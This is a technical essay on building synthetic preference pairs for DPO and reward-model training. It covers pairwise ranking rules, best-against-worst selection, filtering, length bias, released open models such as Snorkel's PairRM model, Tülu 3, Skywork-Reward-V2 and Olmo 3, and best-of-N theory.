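Suppose the policy has written five goldfish poems, A to E. The ranker compares every pair in both orders, which gives 20 confidence scores. In this invented example, the poem in the row comes first in the input, and a positive score means the ranker rated it above the poem in the column.

| First poem | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | −0.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
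| B | −0.2 | – | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.7 | – | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| D | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.5 | – | 0.3 |
| E | −1.8 | −1.4 | −1.1 | 0.1 | – |

The table contains both problems described above. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, whichever response in each pair comes first. Between D and E, the response that comes first wins. Jiang and colleagues propose three rules for turning such a table into a ranking.

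MaxWins counts each poem's wins. Each poem is in eight comparisons, four in each position. A, B and C win six each, while D and E win one each. The cycle causes the three-way tie at the top, and the order effect causes the tie at the bottom.

MaxLogits also uses the size of each confidence. A poem's total is the sum of its row minus the sum of its column. For A this is 4.4 − (−2.8) = 7.2. The other totals are 6.6 for B, 2.8 for C, −6.6 for D and −10.0 for E, so A becomes the chosen response and E the rejected one. In this example, every confidence includes an advantage of 0.2 for the poem that comes first. The subtraction cancels this advantage, which is why the ranker compares each pair in both orders.

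The third rule is a single bubble-sort pass. It shuffles the poems, compares the first two, and then compares the winner with each remaining poem in turn. This takes four comparisons, or eight readings if each pair is read in both orders. However, the result can depend on the shuffle. In the order A, B, C, D, E, the winner is C, because A beats B and then loses to C. If the pass starts with C, A and B, the winner is B, and if it starts with B, C and A, the winner is A. The pass also finds only the best poem. A second pass over the other four finds the worst, which brings the total to 14 readings, compared with 20 for reading every pair in both orders.

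Jiang and colleagues made MaxLogits the default, although its measured advantage was small. On news summaries, its choices scored 47.39 for word overlap with the reference, compared with 47.29 for each of the other two rules. The single pass did best on one measure for the sentence-writing task. Later work still uses the other two rules, which are simpler or need less compute. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) picks the best of N responses with one shuffled pass, and *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes the win rate over all pairs as a baseline reward for reinforcement learning.

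Counting wins offers a guarantee that can hold even when some of the ranker's preferences form cycles. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) considers responses that are either acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose three poems are acceptable and two are not, and the ranker always prefers an acceptable poem to an unacceptable one. If each pair contributes one win, every acceptable poem has at least two wins. An unacceptable poem can beat only the other unacceptable one, so it has at most one. The poem with the most wins must therefore be acceptable, and the one with the fewest must be unacceptable. Mistakes and cycles within each group don't affect this result, but a single mistake between the groups can break the guarantee.

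Filling in the full table for a whole dataset takes a lot of compute. At 20 ordered comparisons per prompt, 20,000 prompts need 400,000 forward passes per round, compared with 100,000 for a pointwise model. Each pairwise pass also processes a longer input, because it includes two responses. PairRM is small enough to keep this practical, and the comparisons can run in parallel.

### What a long answer hides

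PairRM reads at most 1,224 tokens of the prompt and 412 tokens of each of the two responses, for a total of 2,048. A token is a word or part of a word, and 412 tokens are roughly 300 words of English. If a response has 1,000 tokens, PairRM does not read 588 of them, or 59%.

If the software keeps only the beginning of each response, as is common, the ranker can't detect an error in the last step of a calculation, a bug near the end of a program or an essay that breaks off mid-sentence. If two responses share their first 412 tokens, the ranker receives the same text for both, so only their order can affect the verdict. It also can't distinguish a response of 450 tokens from one of 2,000 by length, so it could favour longer answers below the limit but couldn't penalise excessive length above it. Long prompts cause a similar problem, since the ranker can't check a summary against parts of a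 document it doesn't receive.

DPO has no such restriction, because its loss uses the probability of the whole response. If the 1,000-token response is chosen, training treats all 1,000 tokens as preferred, although the ranker evaluated only 412. The simplest precaution is to discard pairs with a response above the limit or send them to a ranker that accepts longer inputs. Discarding them removes labels based on partial evidence, but also the detailed explanations and long programs that a model might learn the most from.

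### Choosing two responses from many

Once the ranker has ordered the responses, the developer chooses two to form the training pair. Pace and colleagues' method, West-of-N, takes the best and the worst ("West" combines the two words). It follows the loop described earlier, using a base preference model trained on existing pairs as the ranker. For each unlabelled prompt, it selects the two of the N responses for which the base model gives the highest probability that one is better than the other. After an optional filtering step, the developer adds the new pairs to the original data and trains a new preference model on both.

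Pace and colleagues approximate this search by pairing the best and worst of the N responses. In the goldfish table, both definitions select A and E. The method assumes the ranker makes fewer mistakes when two responses are further apart, and Jiang and colleagues found PairRanker's accuracy did rise with the difference in rank. Pace and colleagues also proved a bound on the share of wrong labels, which depends on the base model's accuracy.

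Another option is to pair the best response with a random one. The rejected response is then more typical of the policy's writing, so the pair is more likely to target an ordinary weakness than a rare failure. But the label is less reliable. With five responses, the random one is the runner-up a quarter of the time. In the goldfish example, it is also C a quarter of the time, and C beat A in their direct comparison. Pace and colleagues got a less accurate reward model from these pairs than from best-against-worst pairs.

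Another weakness of pairing the best and worst responses is that increasing N doesn't reliably improve performance. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) raised the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200 and trained four models with DPO. Performance fluctuated or fell. They then picked responses at seven points in each prompt's reward distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They trained 21 versions of each model, one for each possible pair of points.

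Rejecting the response two standard deviations below the mean usually worked best. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing it with the response two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about three percentage points more than pairing the best response with the worst. Training on best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of overfitting. An extremely bad response may be so easy to reject that the model learns little about its usual mistakes.

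For practical use, they recommend taking the best of all N responses as chosen and the worst of five random ones as rejected. They call the worst of five a good proxy for two standard deviations below the mean, but if rewards are normally distributed, as they assume, it averages only 1.16 below. The rule may therefore work mainly because it avoids the lowest extreme. The gain from extra sampling was small. Their rule reached 49.1% with 400 responses per prompt, while an earlier project had reported 48.2% for best against worst with only five.

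Another option is to select responses at random, with higher-reward ones more likely to be kept. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) accepts each response with probability e^((r − r_max)/β), where r is its reward and r_max is the highest reward among the remaining responses. If β is 1, a response that scores 1.4 points below the highest has a 25% chance of acceptance, and one 2.4 points below has a 9% chance. The accepted responses approximate what the policy would write after ideal training, and a ranker can then label pairs of them. This method needs one score per response, so PairRM's pairwise confidences would have to be converted first.

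### Tournaments for large samples

Comparing all pairs becomes impractical as the number of responses per prompt, N, grows. Pace and colleagues used 64 responses per prompt, which gives 2,016 pairs, or 4,032 ordered comparisons. They used an elimination tournament instead. It begins with 32 random matches. The 32 winners are then matched against one another until one is left, which takes 31 matches. The 32 losers go through another 31 matches, in which the loser advances. The tournament finds the best and worst responses in 94 matches.

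*Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) uses a tournament tree to pick only the best of N responses, which takes N − 1 matches. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) also scores the eliminated responses by averaging the scores each received in its matches.

Elimination is more sensitive to ranker errors than a full table. The best of 64 responses has to win six matches, so if the ranker were right in 90% of matches, independently of one another, the best response would win the tournament only 53% of the time. In a full table, one wrong verdict affects only one of its 63 pairings. This is less of a problem for training pairs than it may seem, because the response that knocks out the best one may be nearly as good.

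*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes two ways to reduce the risk. The judge can repeat each match several times and take a majority vote, which corrects random errors but not consistent ones. It can also judge a sample of all possible matches and calculate Elo ratings from the results, so no response drops out after a single defeat.

### Filters and the pairs they discard

**Ranker confidence.** Pace and colleagues kept only the pairs for which the base model's confidence was above a cut-off, and chose the cut-off by testing the resulting reward model. This removes pairs whose responses the ranker can barely tell apart, which are the most likely to be mislabelled. A simple addition is to discard pairs such as D and E, for which the ranker's choice changes with the order of the responses. However, filtering also removes close comparisons that could teach fine distinctions between two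 good responses. An earlier study of summaries found that such filtering made reward models worse when people had supplied the labels. Pace and colleagues suggest that a close pair is more useful with a human label, since a person's judgement is nearer to the truth than the base model's. The filter also doesn't remove confident mistakes, such as those of a ranker that overrates rhyme.

**Likelihood under the policy.** The second filter in West-of-N adds the log-probabilities that the policy assigns to the two responses and discards the pairs with the lowest sums. It is meant to remove strange responses that the ranker may score wrongly because it was trained on nothing similar. It also discards responses that are rare because they are unusually good, which are the ones that sampling many responses is supposed to find. Longer responses also tend to have lower sums. At an average log-probability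 of −0.5 per token, a 100-token response totals −50 and a 400-token response totals −200. Unless the developer divides by length, the filter removes long responses even when their wording is ordinary.

With a pointwise model, a minimum margin between the two scores works as a confidence filter, because the Bradley-Terry formula converts score margins into confidence. Xiao and colleagues' results support having a minimum. When they paired responses two standard deviations and one standard deviation above the mean, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate was only 34.6%. A maximum margin removes contrasts that are too easy and responses with anomalous scores, but it also discards clear examples of failures that a developer may want the model to avoid, such as dangerous advice. A fixed margin affects prompts unequally because rewards vary much more for some than for others, so measuring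 the margin in each prompt's own standard deviations is safer.

**Near-duplicate removal.** Similar responses can cause harm even when the label is right. DPO can lower the probability of both responses as long as it lowers the rejected one more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and show that the lost probability can shift to worse responses. In one experiment, they trained a small model to answer "No" rather than "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose sharply.

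They found the same problem when training models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, the model wrote two responses, and they labeled a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal. If both responses were of the same type, PairRM chose between them. Both were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to increase it. Choosing at random between responses of the same type had much the same effect, so PairRM's rankings did not cause the drop. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also attributes displacement to pairs of similar responses, but changes the loss to penalize the rejected response less instead of removing the pair.

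Comparing the texts is not enough to find the harmful pairs. Razin and colleagues tested edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and it didn't predict displacement. Their own measure, the CHES score, uses the model's internal vectors. If h₊ and h₋ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, then

CHES = h₊ · h₋ − h₊ · h₊

A higher score means a more harmful similarity. For example, if h₊ is (2, 1), an h₋ of (2, 2) gives 6 − 5 = 1, while an h₋ of (−1, 2) gives 0 − 5 = −5. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well. The filter therefore discarded at least 85% of the data. Some of the discarded pairs could be valuable, such as two solutions that differ only in one wrong digit, because that difference is what the model should learn.

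**Length matching.** Snorkel AI acknowledged that PairRM may favour longer responses and that its model's answers grew longer after training. A developer can counter this by keeping only pairs whose responses are similar in length, say within 10% of each other, or by searching the N responses for the pair with the best contrast that meets this condition. The policy then can't reduce its loss merely by writing more. But sometimes the longer response is better because it answers all parts of the question, and length matching discards these useful pairs along with the biased ones. The lengths should be those of the full responses, since two responses that reach PairRM's 412-token limit may differ greatly in length.

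Filters can also interfere with one another. Razin and colleagues adjusted the CHES score for length because the original version tends to be high when the rejected response is longer. Removing pairs that score high on the original version would mostly keep pairs with a longer chosen response, which would strengthen the bias that length matching is meant to remove. Using many filters can also leave little data. If five filters each kept 70% of pairs independently, 20,000 prompts would yield only about 3,400 pairs. Prompts that the policy answers nearly the same way every time would be among the first to be removed.

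## What released open models show

Several developers have released models trained on synthetic preference pairs and described how they made the pairs. The fullest account of a loop built around a small ranker comes from Snorkel AI, which sells software for labelling data with rules. Alex Ratner, one of its founders, helped introduce data programming. The company was reporting on its own models and had a commercial interest in showing that the method works.

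### A reward model built from rules

In 2023, two of the company's developers took OpenAssistant and Dolly, two open collections of instructions with answers written by people, and used labelling functions to label the answers as high or low quality. *Programmatically scaling human preferences and alignment in GenAI* (Tran, 2024) describes some functions that favoured answers containing a list or a thank-you, and others that marked down answers that answered a question with another question. Other functions used outside measures, such as how close the answer was in meaning to the instruction. The developers then trained a pointwise reward model on the combined labels. The work took them a day.

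Snorkel AI's *How we built better GenAI with programmatic data development* (2023) describes a blind test in which employees and an outside labelling firm compared answers from the collections with ChatGPT's. The original answers won 37.8% of the comparisons, and those selected with the quality model's help won 46.7%. The developers projected that raising the score threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the win rate from 44% to 53% but reduce the number of remaining answers from 11,050 to 823. The scores therefore contained information about quality, at least for answers that people had written.

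Response length was one of the quality model's inputs. That made sense for this data because the developers found that volunteers' answers to writing tasks were often too short and showed little effort. It makes less sense for a language model's answers, which are rarely too short.

The company next used the reward model to rank a language model's own responses to 10,000 prompts and trained the language model on the resulting pairs with DPO. Tran reports that the language model's AlpacaEval score rose from 77.80 to 85.20. These scores must come from the first version of the test, which had a weaker baseline, because GPT-4 Turbo led the AlpacaEval 2.0 table at the time with 50%. Pairing the best response with the worst gave a score of 83.96, while choosing pairs at random gave 81.49. When a reward model from the Open Assistant project supplied the preferences, the score was 83.31.

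With AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of nearly two points if each comparison counts as a win or a loss. The gain of 7.4 points is almost four times as large, so it is very unlikely to be chance. But the best-against-worst pairs led the random pairs by only 2.5 points, and the company's reward model led the Open Assistant one by only 1.9. The true error is somewhat smaller because both models in each comparison answered the same instructions, but chance could still explain either lead. The evidence that DPO on self-generated pairs raised the score is therefore stronger than the evidence that labels from rules were better than other labels. Some of the gain may also come from longer answers, since AlpacaEval had no length correction until 2024.

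### Three rounds with an off-the-shelf ranker

In January 2024, Snorkel AI released *Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO*, the model that made its approach well known. According to the model card, the company started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model with seven billion parameters. It then ran three rounds of ranking responses with PairRM and training with DPO. Each round used five responses per prompt and a different third of UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 prompts.

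The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 14.72% to 30.22%, placing it third on the leaderboard. When it generated 16 responses to each instruction and PairRM picked one, the win rate reached 34.86%, second only to GPT-4 Turbo. The additional 4.6 points came from extra computation at inference, so 30.22% better measures the effect of training.

This release used none of the company's programmatic labels. In the full method that Snorkel AI (2024) described, users first train a custom reward model on labels from rules, then use it to help produce pairs for DPO. Because AlpacaEval tests general instructions, the company skipped the custom reward model and used PairRM unchanged. The leaderboard result is therefore evidence for the loop and for PairRM, but it does not test labelling functions. The company's evidence for those came from the 2023 experiment and some work with customers. Tran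 mentions a telecommunications company where rules written with its experts improved a classifier of good customer-support responses by 17 points on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. That result doesn't show what happens to a language model trained on the classifier's labels.

Because the weights were public, others could test the model. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, compared it with the Mistral model it started from:

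| Test | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Snorkel AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 14.72% | 30.22% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 17.11% | 26.39% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | 1,676 characters | 2,736 characters |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 12.6 | 20.7 |
| MT-Bench (conversations, scored out of 10) | 7.51 | 7.58 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 66.85 | 70.86 |
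| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 59.15 | 60.83 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 41.93 | 36.77 |

The large gains were on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a GPT-4 model compares each answer with a baseline's. Scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades each answer alone, barely changed. Results on tests with fixed answers were mixed, and the model lost more than five points in mathematics. Wu and colleagues suggest that training towards the preferences PairRM represents can reduce general ability. A ranker that compares answers on overall quality may also favour a fluent solution with a wrong answer.

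They also ran three rounds of DPO themselves, with the same starting model, prompts and ranker. Their model had a raw win rate of 23.39% and a length-controlled win rate of 22.30%, well below the released model's 30.22% and 26.39%. Its MT-Bench score was 7.09, lower than before training. Because they were proposing a rival method, they may have had less reason to get the most out of DPO, although they did tune its settings. Still, the published steps don't specify choices such as the learning rate and the length of training, so two teams could follow them and get quite different models.

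### How much of the gain was length

Training made the model's answers 63% longer. Its raw AlpacaEval win rate rose by 15.5 points and its length-controlled win rate by 9.3, so correcting for length removes about two fifths of the apparent gain. The company's published training files also grew, from 131 megabytes for the first round to 182 for the third, although each round used about the same number of prompts. The responses therefore probably got longer from round to round.

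The model card had raised length only as a possible factor. In April 2024, Tran wrote in Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* that the benchmark and the ranker both favoured longer responses and that this had encouraged the model to write them. The company had asked the leaderboard's maintainers to adjust for length. Tran suggested a length-balanced win rate, which averages the win rate for answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate for shorter answers.

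Dubois and colleagues credit him with the suggestion but chose their regression instead, because the balanced score was easier to manipulate. When they cut GPT-4's weaker answers to a few characters, its win rate rose by 40.8 points under the balanced score and 8.5 under the regression. The regression lowered the score of Snorkel AI's best-of-16 version to 30.0% and moved it down eight places. Two other systems with PairRM in their names, one built on a Mistral model and one on Yi-34B, also fell eight places each. Both gave longer answers than the baseline. This fits Tran's explanation that the ranker's preference for length had carried over to the model.

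The best-of-16 results complicate that explanation. When PairRM picked from 16 responses by the original Mistral model, the average answer length fell from 1,676 to 1,529 characters, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 17.11% to 22.45%. The trained model's answers also became slightly shorter with best-of-16. If PairRM simply ranked longer text higher, its picks should have been longer than average. The worst response of five may have tended to be even shorter, so that the training pairs favoured length even though the best responses were not especially long. DPO may also have magnified a small difference over three rounds. The published averages cover answers to test instructions, not the training pairs, so they can't confirm either explanation.

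The company chose PairRM for a general benchmark. Tran wrote that the company would probably not use it for customers, because only the customers' own experts can define a good response. For example, a bank's assistant must never give anything like personal financial advice, and a general ranker cannot be expected to enforce that rule.

### Many writers and one strong judge

Later open releases moved away from using a small ranker to sort one model's responses. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published its data and methods for Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1, in *Tulu 3* (2024). For each prompt, Ai2 sampled responses from four models chosen at random from a pool of open and proprietary models. GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average rating became the chosen response, and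 a random one with a lower average became the rejected response.

This produced most of the 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and the 334,302 for the 70-billion one. In 19,444 of the pairs (7% of the smaller model's data and 6% of the larger one's), one response came from the Tülu model itself after supervised fine-tuning. The developers call these pairs on-policy, although the other response came from a different model. In a test with the same prompts, adding such pairs gave a better average than using only outside responses.

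The developers trained on these pairs in a single pass, with a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response in tokens:

loss = −log sigmoid(β · (log(π(A)/π₀(A))/|A| − log(π(B)/π₀(B))/|B|))

Here |A| and |B| are the lengths of the two responses in tokens. Suppose training makes every token more probable, so that each adds 0.01 to the log-ratio. A 100-token response then has a log-ratio of 1, and a 400-token response has a log-ratio of 4. Dividing by length gives 0.01 for both, so a long chosen response no longer gets a larger margin just for having more tokens. The division doesn't correct for a judge's preference for long answers, because the labels stay the same.

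For about 20,000 of the smaller model's pairs, the way the developers made each pair determined which response was labeled as preferred. They started with a prompt that set several constraints and a response that met them. GPT-4o then relaxed one constraint, and the developers used a response to the altered prompt as the rejected response to the original. If the original prompt asked for a four-line poem about a goldfish without the letter e, the rejected poem might have four lines but contain the letter. These pairs helped the model follow precise instructions better. Similar sets for mathematics and code didn't improve the skills they targeted and slightly lowered the average score, so the developers left them out.

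The developers also tried filtering a set of more than 66,000 generated pairs, using programs to check whether the chosen responses met the constraints. About 26,000 pairs passed. Adding these pairs improved instruction-following by only one point and slightly lowered the average score. The developers put unchecked pairs of this kind in the final mix. The checked labels were presumably more accurate, but that didn't make up for the loss of data or variety.

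Adding more prompts improved performance. The developers also expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by combining its four responses per prompt in new ways, but average performance hardly changed. Replacing the responses and ratings in existing datasets with newly generated ones improved results. Their final mix beat UltraFeedback by 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and by 1.8 for the smaller one. They suggest that the larger model gained more because it was already better than most of the models that generated UltraFeedback's responses.

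The choice of judge made little difference. Five judges, from Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-4o, labelled the same 10,000 prompts and responses, and the models trained on their labels had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3. Training settings had a much larger effect. On UltraFeedback, with all other settings fixed, the length-normalised version of DPO gave an average of 53.4 after three passes through the data and 57.3 after one. The model had scored 55.7 before preference training, so one pass improved it and three passes made it worse. Ordinary DPO, in the only configuration the developers list, gave an average of 55.2.

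### People checking a sample of millions

Skywork AI again used human annotators, but only for a small part of its dataset. Its developers gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They focused on deciding which existing labels to trust and wrote no new responses.

The first stage had eight iterations and produced about a million pairs. In each iteration, people verified some labels and the developers tested the current reward model against them. They then looked for similar pairs in the unverified pool, with more from the areas where the model did badly. If p is the probability that the model gives to the human choice, the number of pairs retrieved is

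k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and 8 · (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

The developers therefore retrieved eight similar pairs for each mistake, four for a low-confidence correct answer with p = 0.6, and one for a high-confidence correct answer with p = 0.9. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. The developers combined the models' votes and used the resulting labels to train the next reward model.

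The second stage used no human labellers. A pair stayed if its existing label matched the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage. Otherwise, language models judged the pair. A separate reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, provided another check. In all, 26 million pairs remained. Such a filter can keep a wrong label when the reward model makes the same mistake, so the result depends heavily on the first stage.

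In experiments on one iteration, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human verification raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using them without examples.

However, the benefit of human labels depended on how much help the annotators had, including help from language models. When they had only the conversation and the two responses, the gain over the starting model was 0.4 points. It rose to 1.1 points when they also had notes, written by a language model, on what a good response to that prompt should contain, and to 3.2 points with the full procedure, which included search engines and help from other language models. The sets of pairs for these three tests differed by up to 0.6 points to begin with, so the gain of 0.4 may not be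 real.

Curation also mattered more than volume. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs gave no improvement over the small initial set. But when the developers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in pairs from the discarded pool and added them to the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. This gain would be hard to explain unless many of the original labels were wrong, at least by the standard of those benchmarks.

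The smallest of these models is the most relevant for anyone building a loop like the one from 2024. It has 0.6 billion parameters, only slightly more than PairRM, but its average score of 70.9 almost equals the 71.2 of Skywork AI's earlier 27-billion-parameter model. The developers trained it on inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, so it can process long responses that PairRM would cut off.

These scores measure agreement with benchmark labels, so they are only indirect evidence of policy quality. The Skywork developers found that, among strong reward models, gains on RewardBench, the standard benchmark, didn't reliably carry over to newer ones. *Tulu 3* likewise warns that a reward model that does well on such benchmarks doesn't necessarily train a better policy. The public models are also less varied than their number suggests. Of the top 20 on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model, directly or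 indirectly, or had very similar training data. A developer who combines several of them by voting may therefore get few independent votes.

### Labels from a deliberate gap in quality

Ai2 took another approach for Olmo 3, a later family of open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training the model to imitate certain responses no longer helped, so the developers paired these responses with clearly worse ones to get a useful signal again. They used the resulting dataset, Dolci Think DPO, in one stage of DPO for the versions of Olmo 3 that reason at length before answering. Its prompts include 19,365 on following precise instructions and 13,236 on algorithms in Python.

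Under the principle the developers call delta learning, the difference between the two responses matters more than how good either one is. This is plausible because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Suppose the chosen response solves an equation correctly but clumsily, and the rejected one divides by zero along the way. A model that already solves equations neatly gains nothing from imitating the clumsy solution, but training on the pair can still push it away from dividing by zero.

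The method also makes labelling easier, because a developer can label a pair without a judge if one response comes from a much weaker source. Kim and colleagues did this by ranking configurations of LLaMA by size and prompt. Their assumed order failed where two configurations were about equally good, which is less likely when the gap is wide. However, the policy may learn to avoid the weaker source's style instead of its errors. Some rejected responses may also be too bad to be useful, since Xiao and colleagues got better results when they avoided the very worst ones. *Olmo 3* used the idea for a reasoning model with a large mix of prompts, and the benefit in other settings is less certain. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports average changes of less than one percentage point in small models.

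### Tracing a gain to its cause

The four releases share the basic idea of training on pairs with few or no new human labels, but almost everything else differs:

| Release | Who writes the responses | Where the labels come from | What filtering does | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO | The policy | PairRM | Keeps the best and worst of five | Three |
| Tülu 3 | A pool of models, with the policy in a small share of pairs | Mostly GPT-4o ratings | Little; the developers tried program checks and left them out | One |
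| Skywork-Reward-V2 | The sources of existing public datasets | People with tools, language models and reward models | Keeps 26 million of 40 million pairs | Eight with people, then an automatic stage |
| Olmo 3 | Sources of clearly different quality | The gap in quality | Makes the rejected response clearly worse | One |

Together they show that such recipes work at scale. A ranker with 0.4 billion parameters was enough to improve a model with seven billion on several tests, and more than 300,000 synthetic pairs improved a model with 70 billion. A developer who copies either recipe can reasonably expect some gain, though Wu and colleagues' attempt shows that it may be smaller than the original.

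It is much harder to say which ingredient caused the improvement, because the Snorkel AI model differed from its starting point in several ways at once. It had gone through three rounds of training on new prompts, 60,000 in all, and its own responses, with PairRM's choices as labels. Isolating PairRM's contribution would require repeating the run with random labels, and then with labels that always favour the longer response. If the run with length-based labels matched the released model, PairRM would have added little beyond a preference for length.

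The Tülu 3 results come closer to such a test, because its developers often changed one thing at a time. However, they tried many mixes and chose the final one for its average score on their development tests. The mixes they list score between about 60.5 and 62.3. Changing only the random seed in the earlier supervised stage moved the 70-billion-parameter model's average between 70.0 and 72.6, a wider range. Some of the small differences between mixes may therefore be noise, and the highest-scoring mix will tend to look better than it is. The final Tülu 3 models also went through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers after DPO, so their published scores reflect both stages.

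Released models are also a selected sample. A team that gets a worse model from synthetic pairs usually has no reason to publish it, and Tülu 3 is unusual in listing the datasets that failed. The success of released models therefore doesn't show how often the method fails.

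## What the mathematics guarantees

Unlike the records of released models, mathematical results come with conditions stated in advance, such as a limit on the size of the ranker's errors. The results are useful only if those conditions are realistic, and several results measure success by the ranker's preferences instead of people's.

### How accurate a best-against-worst label is

Pace and colleagues proved a guarantee for West-of-N, which pairs the best and worst of N responses. The theorem assumes that, for any prompt and any two responses, the ranker's estimate of the probability that one response is better than the other is within e of the true probability. As N grows without limit, the label for which response in the pair is better is right with probability at least 1 − 2e.

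The proof compares the chosen response C and the rejected response R with any other two responses, A and B, that the policy could write:

1. The ranker's estimate for C and R is at most e too high, so p(C, R) ≥ q(C, R) − e.
2. The method picks the pair with the highest estimate, so q(C, R) ≥ q(A, B).
3. The estimate for A and B is at most e too low, so q(A, B) ≥ p(A, B) − e.

Together, these give p(C, R) ≥ p(A, B) − 2e. This holds for every A and B, including the pair with the clearest true preference. If that preference is certain, p(A, B) is 1, so p(C, R) is at least 1 − 2e.

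With e = 0.1, the label is right at least 80% of the time. With e = 0.25, the guarantee drops to 50%, no better than a coin toss. The real accuracy may be much higher. If "right" means only that most people would agree with the label, any e below 0.25 guarantees a right label for every prompt, because p(C, R) is then above one half.

The proof requires a pair of responses for which the true preference is certain. A factual question easily provides one, such as a correct answer and a string of nonsense. A request for a goldfish poem may not, if the policy writes only competent poems. If the clearest true preference among its poems is 0.85 and e = 0.1, the guarantee falls from 0.8 to 0.65. The same argument works for a finite sample, where the guarantee is the clearest true preference among the N responses, minus 2e. A larger N helps by making a clear contrast more likely.

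The condition that the error is at most e for every pair is harder to meet. The rankers that Pace and colleagues used agreed with held-out human labels on 66.9% to 72.5% of pairs, but e can't be calculated from these figures, because they are averages and count only which response wins. PairRM probably fails the condition. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that it often gives extreme probabilities to pairs of responses with nearly the same meaning. If the true probability for such a pair is 0.5 and PairRM outputs 0.95, then e is at least 0.45 and the guaranteed accuracy is at most 10%, which is too low to be useful.

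### Why extremes attract mistakes

Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses also tends to select the ranker's largest errors. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring of five responses is then 0.82 above the mean in quality, and its score is also 0.82 too high. With 64 responses, both figures rise to about 1.7. The lowest-scoring response is below the mean and underrated by the same amounts, so the average difference between the two scores is twice the difference in quality.

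In this example, the labels still become more accurate as N grows, because the real difference grows too. The outcome is worse if the ranker makes a few very large errors. Suppose it overrates one unusual layout so much that any poem using it becomes the chosen response, however bad the poem is. If the policy uses that layout in one poem out of 200, the chance that a sample contains at least one such poem rises from 2.5% with five poems to 27% with 64.

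The theorem assumes that such errors don't occur, so it shows no harm from a large N. Pace and colleagues acknowledge the risk but saw no such harm in their experiments, which went up to N = 64. On summaries, label accuracy, as judged by GPT-4, rose with N.

### How far selection moves the policy

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy measures how strongly best-of-N changes what a user receives. To calculate it, describe each response by u, the share of the policy's responses that score lower. If the policy almost never writes the same response twice, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. After best-of-N, its density is N · u^(N−1), which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the selected responses:

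divergence = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 0.81 for N = 5 and 3.17 for N = 64, in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The formula is only an upper limit, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers had treated it as exact. Suppose a policy has two possible responses and writes each half the time. Selection can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, however large N is. The formula is approximately accurate when N is small enough that repeated responses are unlikely. For prompts with little variation in the answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", it was far too high even at about 20 samples.

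Best-of-N beats a single response from the same policy in at most N/(N + 1) of comparisons, or 83% for N = 5, because each of the N + 1 samples is equally likely to be the best and N of them belong to best-of-N. But this calculation uses the same reward model to select the response and judge the comparison, so a high win rate shows only that the selection was strong.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) showed that best-of-N is also the exact solution of the standard reinforcement learning objective with a penalty on drift, for a particular reward and a penalty weight of β = 1/(N − 1). If repeats are rare, the reward is essentially the logarithm of the share of responses that score no higher. Only the order of the responses affects this reward, so a ranker that exaggerates its scores does no extra damage. The logarithm also makes avoiding bad responses more important than finding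 excellent ones, since moving from the 1st to the 2nd percentile raises the reward as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th.

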